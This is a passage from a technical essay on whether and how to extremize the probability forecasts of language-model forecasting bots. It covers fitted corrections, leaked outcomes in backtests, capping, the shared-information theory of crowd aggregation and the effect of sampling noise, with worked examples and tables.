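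Murphy comes closer to separating the parts of a fitted correction. In preliminary tests on ForecastBench with the model Kimi K2.5, Murphy compared ordinary Platt scaling with the version that adds an offset for each source of questions. The results are in *Brier Index* points, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Prompt | Ordinary Platt scaling | With source offsets | Added by the offsets |
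|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the crowd's forecast | +0.72 | +0.98 | +0.26 |
| Leaves it out | +1.48 | +1.80 | +0.32 |

A gain of 1.48 points would lower a bot's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.081. The offsets provide about a quarter of the total gain in the top row and a fifth in the bottom one. The rest comes from the shared slope and intercept together, so even here the contribution of extremizing alone is unknown. The gains are smaller when the prompt includes the crowd's forecast, probably because the model then starts from an already well-calibrated number.

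Murphy found no statistically clear gain from calibrating the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in the main results, on 400 ForecastBench questions. A separate test used a rule that could move this model's forecasts toward 50% when its runs disagreed. The rule allowed factors of 1 or less, and cross-validation chose exactly 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. These tests don't rule out a small benefit from extremizing, but they give the maker of a Gemini bot no reason to copy the factor that worked well for o3.

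### Corrected bots against uncorrected people

A gain of a few percent can determine whether a bot appears to beat human forecasters. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine as better than the human crowd. Its Brier score was 0.0999 before rescaling and 0.0934 after. The crowd scored 0.0952, so the bot beat it only after rescaling. The developers had not rescaled the crowd's forecasts.

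Critics objected to the comparison because rescaling needs no knowledge of the questions, so anyone could rescale the crowd's forecasts too, and these might also improve. The original comparison is a fair way to judge a finished bot against the number that a website displays. It is not a fair test of whether a language model understands events better than people do, because the bot's advantage may come entirely from the rescaling. *AIA Forecaster* says that a fair comparison arguably has to correct both the bot's and the crowd's forecasts, and cites *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a 2024 critique on the forum LessWrong.

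The Bridgewater bot also needed extremizing to beat human forecasters. With its supervisor but without extremizing, it scored 0.1125, slightly behind the superforecasters' 0.1110. With extremizing, it scored 0.1076. It stayed ahead when the human forecasts were rescaled too, even by the factor that gave them the best score, a check FiveThirtyNine's developers did not make. But the bot's lead over the unscaled superforecasters has a p-value of 0.15, so the order could easily be different on another set of questions.

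### Overfitting and poor transfer

Fitting one or two parameters to several hundred questions carries little risk of fitting noise. The larger risk is that future questions will differ from the ones used for fitting. In *AIA Forecaster*, fitting to an older question set kept only about half of the improvement, and on Kalshi questions the fitted correction made one model's forecasts worse.

Leaving out one question at a time doesn't prevent this, because the remaining questions come from the same sources and often the same dates. If stock prices rose that month, a correction fitted to questions about other stocks will reflect the rise. A more realistic test fits the correction to questions that resolved earlier and applies it to later ones, as Dai and colleagues did.

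Failed runs can also distort the fitted factor. Murphy notes that a run that crashes, from a network timeout for instance, counts as a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth crashes, their average falls to 86%. Averaging in log odds gives 91%, and a factor of 5/4 would restore exactly 95%. Extremizing would then improve the score by correcting for a software fault, and the best factor would not reflect the model's judgment. Bot makers can avoid this by dropping failed runs before fitting the factor.

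### Leaked outcomes

Another problem with backtests is that the bot may find the answer when it searches the web. A search engine can return a page that carries an old date but has changed since. *AIA Forecaster* describes a search restricted to July 2024 that returned a share price from July 2025, because the page displayed live prices.

Leaks make a bot look more accurate than it is, and they can also make extremizing look more effective than it is. A model with a hint of the outcome in its input may give it too little weight and forecast 80% when 100% would be right. Nearly all such forecasts are on the correct side of 50%, so moving them toward 0% or 100% nearly always improves them.

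To see how large the effect could be, suppose a perfectly calibrated bot gives each event in a set an 80% chance, but a share s of them are leaked and all of those happen. The overall frequency is then 0.8 + 0.2s, and the best extremizing factor turns 80% into that frequency.

| Share of questions leaked | Frequency | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| 7% | 81.4% | 1.06 |
| 18% | 83.6% | 1.18 |
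| 58% | 91.6% | 1.72 |
| 79% | 95.8% | 2.26 |

The rows for 7% and 18% correspond to an audit by Murphy, who had a second language model check the bot's search results for leaks. It flagged only 1.5% of the results, but these were spread over 14 questions, which is 7% of the 200 questions in the audit and 18% of the 76 on which the bot had searched the web. Not every flagged result gives away the answer, so the true effect should be smaller than in these rows.

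For the Bridgewater bot, the estimated share of leaked search results was similar, about 1.65%. If the share of affected questions was also similar, leaks could have raised the best factor by perhaps 0.1 or 0.2. They could not have produced a best factor of 2.27 on their own unless the leaked questions were concentrated among the forecasts that most affect the fit.

Some setups leak much more. When the same team tried the model gpt-oss-120b on 1,610 prediction-market questions, 17% of its news queries leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. Its Brier score of 0.1076 was far better than o3's 0.1242, but the team dismissed the result as illusory. If the leaks had revealed the answer to every affected question and the model had still forecast cautiously, a leak on that scale would be enough to make √3 look like the right extremizing factor for a calibrated bot.

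*AIA Forecaster* reports two checks of whether leaks affected its main results. Removing every forecast that its leak detector flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and assigning 50% to the questions with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. This is good evidence that the bot's skill did not come from leaks. But both checks were run without the statistical correction, so they don't show how much the best factor depends on the leaked questions. Refitting the factor without those questions would measure that directly.

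Leaked outcomes can't affect live forecasts, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the forecasts are made. For bots in Metaculus's tournaments in the first half of 2025, extremizing reportedly improved scores by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Choosing the extremizing factor after the questions resolved could still have inflated these gains.

The Bridgewater bot also did well on live questions, with a Brier score of 0.1002 on 64 prediction markets, against 0.1111 for the market prices. The test did not compare the bot with and without extremizing, but it did include a version without search, which scored 0.3609. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and the no-search forecasts were so much worse that the best simple correction would have been to replace them all with 50%. The right extremizing factor therefore depends on the information the model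 has as well as on the model itself.

### Capping

Some successful bot makers cap their forecasts, which looks like the opposite of extremizing. For example, they might change anything above 98% to 98% and anything below 2% to 2%. Among winners of Metaculus's bot tournaments, 38% capped their forecasts, and capping correlated with better results (r = 0.48). This is weak evidence that capping caused their success, because there were few winners and careful developers may be both more likely to cap and better at everything else. Still, there is good reason to expect capping to help under a log-based score such as Metaculus's.

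The table shows how the score on a single question changes when the cap lowers a bot's forecast from 99.9% to 98%.

| Score | Cost if the event happens | Saving if it doesn't | Error rate at which the cap breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0004 | 0.038 | 1.05% |
| Log | 0.019 | 3.0 | 0.64% |

Under the log score, capping one wrong 99.9% forecast gains as much as capping about 156 correct ones loses. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if more than one in 157 of its 99.9% forecasts is wrong. A bot can easily be that unreliable without anyone noticing. It might misread the resolution criteria or rely on an outdated article. Under the Brier score, the cap only helps at a higher error rate, and the gains and losses are both too small to matter much.

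Capping and extremizing are compatible because they act on different forecasts. A bot can move a 70% forecast to 81% and still cap its forecasts at 98%, but the order of the two steps matters. Murphy's bot limits each submitted forecast to between 2% and 98% before any averaging or calibration. If its maker then extremized by a factor of √3, a capped forecast of 98% would become 99.9%, undoing the cap. If the cap came last, every forecast above about 90% would end up at 98%. The bot would then lose the distinction between 91% and 99%, which matters if those forecasts carry different information.

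## Why human crowd forecasts are extremized, and whether the reason carries over

The oldest explanation for why extremizing works comes from research on human crowds. People who forecast the same event usually know different things, and their combined evidence tends to justify a more extreme probability than the average of their forecasts. This can happen even if no forecaster makes a mistake. If this also holds for bots, extremizing should help when the runs find different evidence but not when every run reads the same prompt.

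### Why the average is too cautious

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, illustrate the idea with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see a different flip and estimate that chance. The best estimate is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so an expert who has seen one head says 2/3. If both experts see heads, their average is also 2/3, but two heads in two flips justify an estimate of 3/4.

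The argument behind the example has four premises:

1. The forecasters share a *prior*, the probability they would all give before seeing any evidence about the particular question. Here it is 50%.
2. Each forecaster draws the right conclusion from their own evidence, so each is calibrated.
3. Some of the evidence is private, meaning that only one forecaster has it.
4. The private evidence adds up, so that a person who had all of it would usually move further from the prior than a typical forecaster does.

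If all four hold, the average is usually too close to the prior, because it reflects the amount of evidence that one forecaster has.

The third premise is the hardest to check. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip of the drawn coin, which lands heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads, so both forecasters say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds are 4 to 1 and the right combined forecast is 4/5. The aggregator, the person or program that combines the forecasts, receives two forecasts of 2/3 in either case and can't determine from them which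 answer is right.

Two forecasts of 2/3 can therefore justify a combined forecast of 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, which correspond to extremizing factors of 1, 1.58 and 2 in log odds. The answer is higher for the basket than for the coin of unknown bias because the basket coin's flips are independent once you know which coin it is, so their log odds add up. With the coin of unknown bias, the two flips are partly redundant evidence about how the next flip will land.

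The basket example also shows how calibrated people can produce an underconfident average. Suppose the forecasters see different flips and repeat the game many times.

| Flips | Share of games | Average forecast | How often the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 66.7% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster alone is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.167. Their average scores 0.139, but someone who saw both flips would score 0.100. The average is underconfident on both sides of 50%, the pattern extremizing corrects. Satopää and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Ranjan and Gneiting with showing that averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident in general. Giving some forecasters more weight doesn't solve the problem, because *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and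 Ungar, 2015) shows that any nontrivial weighted average of different forecasts is suboptimal.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains the same effect in terms of individual ignorance. Each forecaster should stay moderate because other people may know something they don't. That is too much caution for the group, which has the missing information. Baron and colleagues imagine a crowd in which everyone says 60% for different reasons. If the prior is 50% and ten people have fully independent evidence, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together they justify odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%. The paper's other reason for extremizing is random error, which does not depend on what anyone knows.

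### How much to extremize

With a 50% prior and evidence that adds up in log odds, the right factor is easy to work out. Let S be the log odds from the evidence that all n forecasters share, and let X be the average log odds from each forecaster's private evidence. The average forecast then has log odds of S + X, whereas all the evidence together gives S + nX. The factor that turns one into the other is

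a = (S + nX) / (S + X).

The factor is n if the forecasters share no evidence and 1 if they share all of it. When S and X point the same way, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)f, where f is the private share of a typical forecaster's evidence. With ten forecasters, a private share of 8% is enough to justify a factor of about √3.

The formula can also give a factor below 1, which moves the average forecast toward 50%. Suppose five forecasters share evidence worth 1.0 in log odds in favor of an event, but each also has private evidence averaging 0.1 against it. Their average log odds are 0.9, or 71%. Pooling the evidence counts the shared part once and subtracts all five private parts, which gives 0.5, or 62%, so the right factor is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An aggregator who sees only the forecasts can't separate the shared evidence from the private evidence, and has to choose a factor that works well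 on average.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, derives such a rule for a 50% prior and normally distributed evidence. If the forecasters are equally well informed, it multiplies their average log odds by

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' evidence across questions with the same answer.

| Correlation | Factor for 2 forecasters | Factor for 10 | Limit for a very large crowd |
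|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correlation matters more than the number of forecasters. At a correlation of 0.8, no crowd is large enough to justify a factor above 1.25.

Satopää and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the evidence on a question is a pool of tiny pieces, some positive and some negative. The event happens if all the pieces add up to more than zero, and each forecaster sees the total of some of them. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both say 60%. The best combined forecast is 60% if they saw the same pieces, 64% if half of each forecaster's pieces were shared, and 75% if none were. Satopää and colleagues also prove that, on any nontrivial problem, a little extremizing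 is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it.

### The push should be away from the prior

The usual extremizing rule moves forecasts away from 50%, but the argument for extremizing only supports moving them away from the prior. If the prior isn't 50%, the rule can move a forecast in the wrong direction.

Suppose the prior is 10%, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 20%. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and each forecaster's odds are 1 to 4, so each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25. Applying both pieces of evidence to the prior gives odds of

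(1/9) × 2.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625,

or a probability of 36%. Extremizing by √3 around 50% gives 8%. Both forecasters found evidence for the event, but the rule lowers the forecast because 20% is below 50%. Extremizing by √3 away from the 10% prior would give 31%, and a factor of 2, which is correct for two independent forecasters, gives exactly 36%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, build this into their definition of extremizing. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. They explain the correction by noting that every forecast already includes the prior, so adding the log odds of n forecasts counts the prior n times, and the aggregator has to subtract n − 1 copies. In the example above, two forecasts with log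 odds of −1.39 add up to −2.77. Subtracting one copy of the prior, −2.20, leaves about −0.58, which is a probability of 36%, as before.

The usual rule moves a forecast in the wrong direction only if the forecast lies between the prior and 50%, like the earlier forecast of 40% with a 33% prior. With the same prior, the rule moves a 20% forecast in the right direction but too far, to 8%. Multiplying the forecast's distance from the prior by √3, in log odds, would give 13%. A tournament's share of Yes answers is only a rough guide to the prior, because the right prior differs between questions. It should be much lower for a question about whether a government will fall this month than for one about whether a stock will rise.

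### When to moderate instead

Lichtendahl and colleagues ask when the aggregator should make the average less extreme. In one of their examples, a lender wants to know whether the next borrower will default. All default rates are equally likely at first, so the prior probability of default is 50%. Two experts each see the records of two past borrowers, and one record is common to both. The first expert sees two defaults and puts the probability at 3/4. The second sees one default and one repaid loan and puts it at 1/2.

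The average is 62.5%. The first expert saw only defaults, so the shared record must be a default and the second expert's private record must be the repaid loan. Together they have seen three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the right answer is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice. If all four records had been different, there would have been three defaults among four borrowers, and the right answer would have been 67%.

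Forecasts from experts with a shared record sometimes need extremizing too. If both experts say 75%, they have seen three borrowers between them, all of whom defaulted, and the right forecast is 80%. The same group can therefore need extremizing on one question and moderating on another, and no single factor can do both. As experts share more of their evidence, the right amount of extremizing shrinks and moderating is right in more cases.

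Lichtendahl and colleagues expect shared information to be common in practice, because experts often have similar training or use similar models. They add that statistical models often pick up similar features from their training data. This concern applies to their own tests, which combine the forecasts of three machine-learning methods.

### Where the square root of three comes from

The factor of √3 in *AIA Forecaster* comes from Neyman and Roughgarden, but they derived it for a different rule. Their experts each estimate a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and the aggregator knows the prior expectation. The aggregator then reports

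average + (d − 1) × (average − prior).

This multiplies the average's distance from the prior by d, using the forecasts themselves rather than their log odds. Neyman and Roughgarden judge the result by its squared error and look for the d with the best worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers every arrangement of evidence that satisfies a condition called *projective substitutes*, which roughly means that each additional expert's evidence is worth less when more is already known.

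Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose two experts each hold a random bit, a 0 or a 1, and they must forecast whether the bits differ. Each expert says 50%, although their two bits together determine the answer. No rule that uses only their forecasts can recover it.

For k experts, the factor in the theorem is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

This factor equals 1.29 for two experts, 1.62 for ten and 1.72 for a hundred, and it approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. The right factor is k if the quantity is the sum of independent signals and each expert sees a different one, but it is 1 if all the experts see the same signal. A worst-case rule uses a value in between because it has to perform tolerably in both situations.

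With ten experts, the theorem guarantees only that the rule improves on the prior by at least 23% as much as someone with all the evidence could, compared with 18% for a plain average. Either method may do much better, but these minimums show that the theorem identifies a safe factor for an unknown group of experts rather than the best factor for a particular group.

The theorem covers yes-or-no events as a special case, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0 and the squared error equal to the Brier score. But the rule then has to be applied to probabilities, because the theorem is derived on that scale. With a 50% prior and a factor of √3, it turns an average of 70% into 85% and an average of 90% into 119%, which would have to be capped at 100%. The log odds version never exceeds 100%, but it is a different rule. In a footnote, Neyman and Roughgarden mention other methods for extremizing probabilities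 and say that their own setting is different.

The theorem doesn't justify multiplying log odds by √3 around 50%. The Bridgewater bot departs from it in at least three ways: it stretches log odds instead of probabilities, pushes away from 50% instead of the prior, and uses the limit for a very large crowd although it has only ten runs. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the log score.

Other assumptions can also justify √3. *Extremizing with the logistic model* describes a log odds model in which √3 is right if a typical forecaster's log odds reflect 1/√3, or about 58%, of the available information. In Neyman's formula, √3 is right for ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.53. These assumptions are reasonable for some crowds, but someone has to check them for each crowd. If √3 improves a bot's score, that shows the factor suits the bot on those questions, but it doesn't confirm the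 theorem.

### Do a bot's runs have private evidence?

The Metaculus template bot draws its five samples from the same model with the same prompt, including the same news summary, so all five are based on the same evidence. In the formula, X is therefore zero and the right factor is 1, however much the five probabilities differ.

The samples may, however, use different parts of the same evidence. Satopää and colleagues allow that two people can read the same newspaper and forecast from different information, because someone who believes that only the economy decides elections may ignore everything else in it. Similarly, one sample might reason about the polls and another about the candidates' finances. If each sample's forecast were cautious because of the evidence it left out, their average would be too close to the prior, like the average forecast of the two people who saw different coin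 flips.

The Bridgewater team tested this objection by giving a language model all ten runs' forecasts and reasoning and asking it for a final forecast, without letting it search for more information. If the runs had useful evidence that only needed combining, this forecast should have beaten the average. It scored 0.1168, worse than the average's 0.1140. The result is only weak evidence against the objection, because *AIA Forecaster* reports that models in this role give too much weight to outliers, and a better model might have found useful evidence to combine.

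The argument applies more naturally to the Bridgewater bot itself, whose ten runs choose their own search queries and can read different articles. If the runs' private evidence were fully independent, a private share of 8% would justify a factor of √3, and 14% would justify 2.27, the best factor for this bot in hindsight. Both shares are low enough to be plausible.

But ten runs that search for news on the same question will often find the same articles. The n in the formula is the number of independent pieces of private evidence, which may be far fewer than ten. If the runs divide only three articles among them, the private share would have to be 37% to justify a factor of √3 and 64% to justify a factor of 2.27. A bot maker could estimate the overlap by comparing which articles the runs read.

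Varying the number of runs also tests the argument. The argument implies a factor of 1 for a single run, since there is nothing to average, and the best factor should rise as the bot averages more runs. If different evidence fully explained a factor of 2.27 for ten runs, Neyman's formula would imply a correlation of 0.38 and the following factors for smaller groups.

| Runs averaged | Predicted best factor |
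|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 2.27 |

If the model itself were underconfident, a single run could need an extremizing factor well above 1. Extremizing single runs made forecasts worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which fits the table, but that test used a different model and tried only one factor. Fitting the factor separately for one, two, five and ten runs of the same bot would be more informative, although noise in the runs could produce a similar pattern.

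A low correlation between runs doesn't prove that they have different evidence, because random variation in the stated probabilities also lowers the correlation. Neyman's formula assumes that each forecast is calibrated given what its forecaster knows, and adding random noise to a forecast makes it uncalibrated. Someone who measured a correlation of 0.5 between five samples from the template bot and extremized by 1.67 would be mistaking noise for differences in evidence.

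Private evidence is more likely when a bot combines different language models, because the models may have learned different facts and were trained in different ways. But they also learned from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions. Suppose five models all give a forecast of 80% because they learned the same false claim about how a court usually rules. Together, the five forecasts contain no more evidence than one of them, but extremizing by √3 raises the combined forecast to 92%.

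The correlation for a group of models can be estimated from past forecasts by measuring how closely the models' log odds move together, separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. For five models with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a factor of 1.67. At 0.9 the factor is 1.09, which moves a 70% forecast to only 72%. Using different models can therefore justify substantial extremizing only if their errors are fairly independent.

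### Superforecasters benefit too

*AIA Forecaster* argues that language model forecasts need extremizing because the models hedge too much toward 50%, probably as a result of their training on human feedback. But in the same paper, extremizing also improved the human superforecasters' median forecast on the ForecastBench questions, which complicates this explanation. The best extremizing factor was 1.72 for the superforecasters' median and 2.27 for the bot.

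The shared-information argument is a natural explanation. Superforecasters read and remember different things, so their combined forecast should be too cautious even if each of them is calibrated. Random error is a less likely cause here because, as *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains, it pulls an average toward 50% but not a median. It is probably a coincidence that 1.72 is close to √3, since Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem is not about medians or log odds.

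Satopää and colleagues seem to disagree with this result, reporting that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs very little or no extremizing. They say this is because superforecasters know a great deal and work in groups, so each forecast already includes most of what the others know. Both findings could be right if the forecasters in ForecastBench shared less information with one another.

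Their own data also show some benefit from extremizing. They tested their model on forecasts by 44 superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 123 events, of which 23 happened. Averaging the forecasts in log odds gave a Brier score of 0.128, and the model, which extremizes whenever the forecasters disagree, lowered it to 0.123. The model used only the forecasts, not the outcomes, to estimate how much to extremize. The 4% gain is similar to the Bridgewater bot's, but with only 123 events it could be due to chance.

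The superforecasters' factor of 1.72 may instead reflect events that turned out to be more predictable than they expected. If an unusually calm month left most things unchanged, forecasters who had allowed for surprises would look underconfident. The bot answered the same questions, so the calm month would also explain part of its factor of 2.27.

In either case, a best factor above 1 doesn't reveal a flaw peculiar to language models. The superforecasters weren't trained on human feedback in the technical sense, yet most of the correction that suited the bot would have suited them too. Going from their factor of 1.72 to the bot's 2.27 takes a further factor of 1.32, which on its own would move a 70% forecast to 75%.

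It would be a mistake, though, to attribute only the difference between the two factors to the model. Ten runs of the same model probably share more of their evidence than a group of people do, so the shared-information argument predicts a smaller factor for the bot than for the superforecasters. The bot's factor was larger, which suggests that something besides private evidence contributes to the bot's need for extremizing. The support for this is weak, because the bot's results barely distinguish 2.27 from √3, which is almost the same as the superforecasters' 1.72.

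## Whether averaging samples creates the need for extremizing

Samples from the same prompt use the same evidence but usually give different probabilities. Averaging them cancels much of this random variation, but it also pulls the result toward 50%. If this pull were the only reason extremizing works, the problem would come from the averaging, and the model's probabilities could be fine. But in the bots with published scores, the pull seems far too small to justify a factor of √3.

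### How noise pulls an average toward 50%

Suppose a model's credence in an event is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and each sample randomly multiplies or divides those odds by 4. Half the samples give 97.3% and half give 69.2%. The two errors are equally large in log odds, but the upward error adds only 7 percentage points while the downward one subtracts 21, because a 90% forecast has little room to rise. The mean of the samples is 83.3%, and multiplying its log odds by 1.37 restores 90%. At a credence of 50%, the errors would cancel. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes the effect to the compression of the probability scale near 0% and 100%.

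A general formula needs a model of the noise. Let each sample's log odds be a center m plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The mean of many samples is then the average of the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), over the noise. This average has no exact formula, but the cumulative normal distribution Φ has almost the same shape:

1/(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ Φ(x√(π/8)).

The constant √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero. Φ(x√(π/8)) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x√(π/8). Noise in x adds πs²/8 to the variance of that comparison, which was 1, so the average is exactly Φ(m√(π/8)/√(1 + πs²/8)). Converting back to the logistic function gives a mean with log odds of about m/√(1 + πs²/8). The factor that restores the center is therefore

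a = √(1 + πs²/8).

| Noise (s) | Range of the middle two-thirds of samples, center 70% | Mean of many samples | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% to 79% | 69% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 46% to 86% | 67% | 1.18 |
| 2 | 24% to 95% | 63% | 1.60 |
| 2.26 | 20% to 96% | 62% | 1.73 |

For forecasts near 50%, the approximation understates the factor by up to about 3%. Noise alone would justify a factor of √3 only if it put a third of the samples outside the range from 20% to 96% when the model's credence was 70%, which would be obvious to anyone who looked at the separate samples.

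### Single samples need the opposite correction

Noise makes single samples too extreme, even though it makes their average too moderate. Suppose a model has calibrated credences of 20%, 50% and 80%, each on a third of the questions. Each sample multiplies the credence's odds by 4, divides them by 4 or leaves them unchanged, with equal probability. A sample of 94% can come only from a credence of 80%, so events with that sample happen 80% of the time. A sample of 80% is equally likely to come from a credence of 80% or 50%, so events with that sample happen 65% of the time.

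| Stated probability | How often the events happen |
|---|---|
| 94% | 80% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 6% | 20% |

The samples look overconfident when an analyst groups them by stated probability, and the 94% forecasts need a factor of 0.5. But if the analyst groups the same samples by the credence behind them, they look underconfident. They average 74.7% on the questions where the credence is 80%, and that average needs a factor of 1.28.

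Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to explain a contradiction in research on human judgment. Psychologists who averaged people's judgments at each objective probability had generally found underconfidence, while those who measured how often people were right at each level of confidence had generally found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data, then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people report their true judgments plus random error.

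Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence this way seem to mean something different by the word than the psychologists who first tried to explain it. The distinction also applies to bots, since in the example the model's credences are perfectly calibrated, yet every stated probability except 50% is overconfident. A bot maker can ignore the distinction when choosing a correction, because the score depends only on the submitted number, but the correction doesn't measure the model's beliefs.

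If noise is the reason for extremizing, the best factor should be below 1 for a single sample and rise as the bot averages more samples. The next table gives approximate factors for a model with calibrated credences whose log odds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions.

| Samples averaged | Best factor, noise of 0.31 | Best factor, noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
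| 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Unlimited | 1.02 | 1.18 |

With a few samples, the two effects of noise roughly cancel, so the mean of five needs almost no correction in either column, though it is still slightly less accurate than the credence. If the samples carried private evidence, the factor would also rise as more of them were averaged, but it would start at 1 for a single run. A factor well above 1 for a single run would count against both explanations.

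Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) make related predictions about people in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*. When estimates differ only by independent errors, their average may be well calibrated. When the estimates are independent of one another given the outcome, their average should be highly diagnostic, meaning it strongly indicates what will happen. Five samples from one prompt resemble repeated estimates by the same judge, so their average may need little correction. Forecasts from different models are closer to the estimates of separate judges.

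Results for real language models partly fit the noise account. Dai and colleagues describe single forecasts as overconfident. They also averaged three samples for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for each of six other models. Averaging improved calibration for six of the seven models, as expected if single samples are too extreme. For Qwen3 32B, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 11.1 to 9.7 percentage points. The gap grew only for Llama 3.1 8B, from 14.0 to 15.3 points. Most of the gap remained for every model, probably because the models also put too much probability on Yes.

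Platt scaling improved the single forecasts in the same experiment. The improvement would be good evidence against the noise account if the fitted slopes showed that single forecasts needed extremizing, but Dai and colleagues don't report the slopes. The gains seem to come mostly from lowering forecasts on questions that usually resolved No.

### When the single samples are calibrated

The noise model assumes that the center is calibrated, which makes the single samples overconfident. A bot's single samples might instead be calibrated. For that case, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any nontrivial weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0% and 100%. They therefore recommend recalibrating the average, and propose doing so with an adjustable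 curve based on the beta distribution.

For two forecasts P₁ and P₂ with equal weights, a short calculation gives the direction of the error. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. The covariance of the average M with the outcome is therefore half the sum of the two variances. The variance of M is smaller than this by a quarter of the variance of P₁ − P₂. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts the outcome from M:

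slope = 1 + Var(P₁ − P₂) / (4 × Var(M)).

A calibrated average would have a slope of 1. The slope exceeds 1 whenever the forecasts differ, so the average is underconfident, and more disagreement makes it more underconfident. For the two people who each saw one flip of a coin from the basket, the slope is 1.5. This slope applies to probabilities, so it isn't an extremizing factor for log odds.

The theorem holds whether the forecasts differ because of private evidence or because of noise. If a bot's single samples are calibrated, their average will therefore need extremizing, even if every sample rests on identical evidence. Noise around a calibrated center would make the single samples overconfident, so if they are calibrated, the center must be too moderate by just enough to offset the noise. Averaging removes the noise and leaves the underconfident center.

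The size of the correction again depends on the noise. With the same assumptions as in the last table, except that the single samples are calibrated, the mean of ten samples needs a factor of about 1.07 when the noise is 0.31 and more than 2 when the noise is 1. So even if a bot's single samples are calibrated, their average may not be, especially if the samples disagree widely.

### How noisy the samples are

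The spread of the bot's ten runs can be calculated from the Brier scores in *AIA Forecaster*, though the paper doesn't report it. On any question, the average squared error of ten forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. A single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, so the variance averaged about 0.0042 across questions. The square root of that gives a typical spread of about 6.5 percentage points.

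Near 70%, a small change in log odds moves the probability by 0.21 times as much, so this spread corresponds to noise of about 0.31. The formula then gives a factor of

√(1 + π × 0.31²/8) ≈ 1.02.

Noise of this size lowers the mean from 70% to about 69.6%. Moving the mean back to 70% would improve the Brier score by 0.00002, whereas extremizing by √3 improved the bot's score by 0.0064.

The estimate of the spread is rough. Elsewhere *AIA Forecaster* gives the score without averaging as 0.1199, which would raise the spread to 7.7 points and the factor at 70% to 1.03. The runs also differed in the articles they found, so the purely random part is probably smaller than either estimate of the spread.

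The same spread matters more near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points change the odds a lot. A spread of 6.5 points would require an extremizing factor of about 1.1 at 90% and 1.3 at 95%. Noise might therefore explain some underconfidence at the extremes. However, most of the bot's gain from extremizing came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, where noise should matter least.

The spread also varies between questions. If the ten runs agreed exactly on 90% of questions, the spread on the other 10% would be about 20 points, which would justify a factor of 1.17 at 70%. To justify a factor of √3 at 70%, the noise would have to give the ten forecasts a variance of about 0.09. Since the average variance is 0.0042, at most about one question in 20 could have that much noise.

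Some other models seem noisier than the Bridgewater bot, but not nearly noisy enough to justify √3. The table applies the same calculation to the GPT-5.1 bot in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* and to two models tested by Dai and colleagues.

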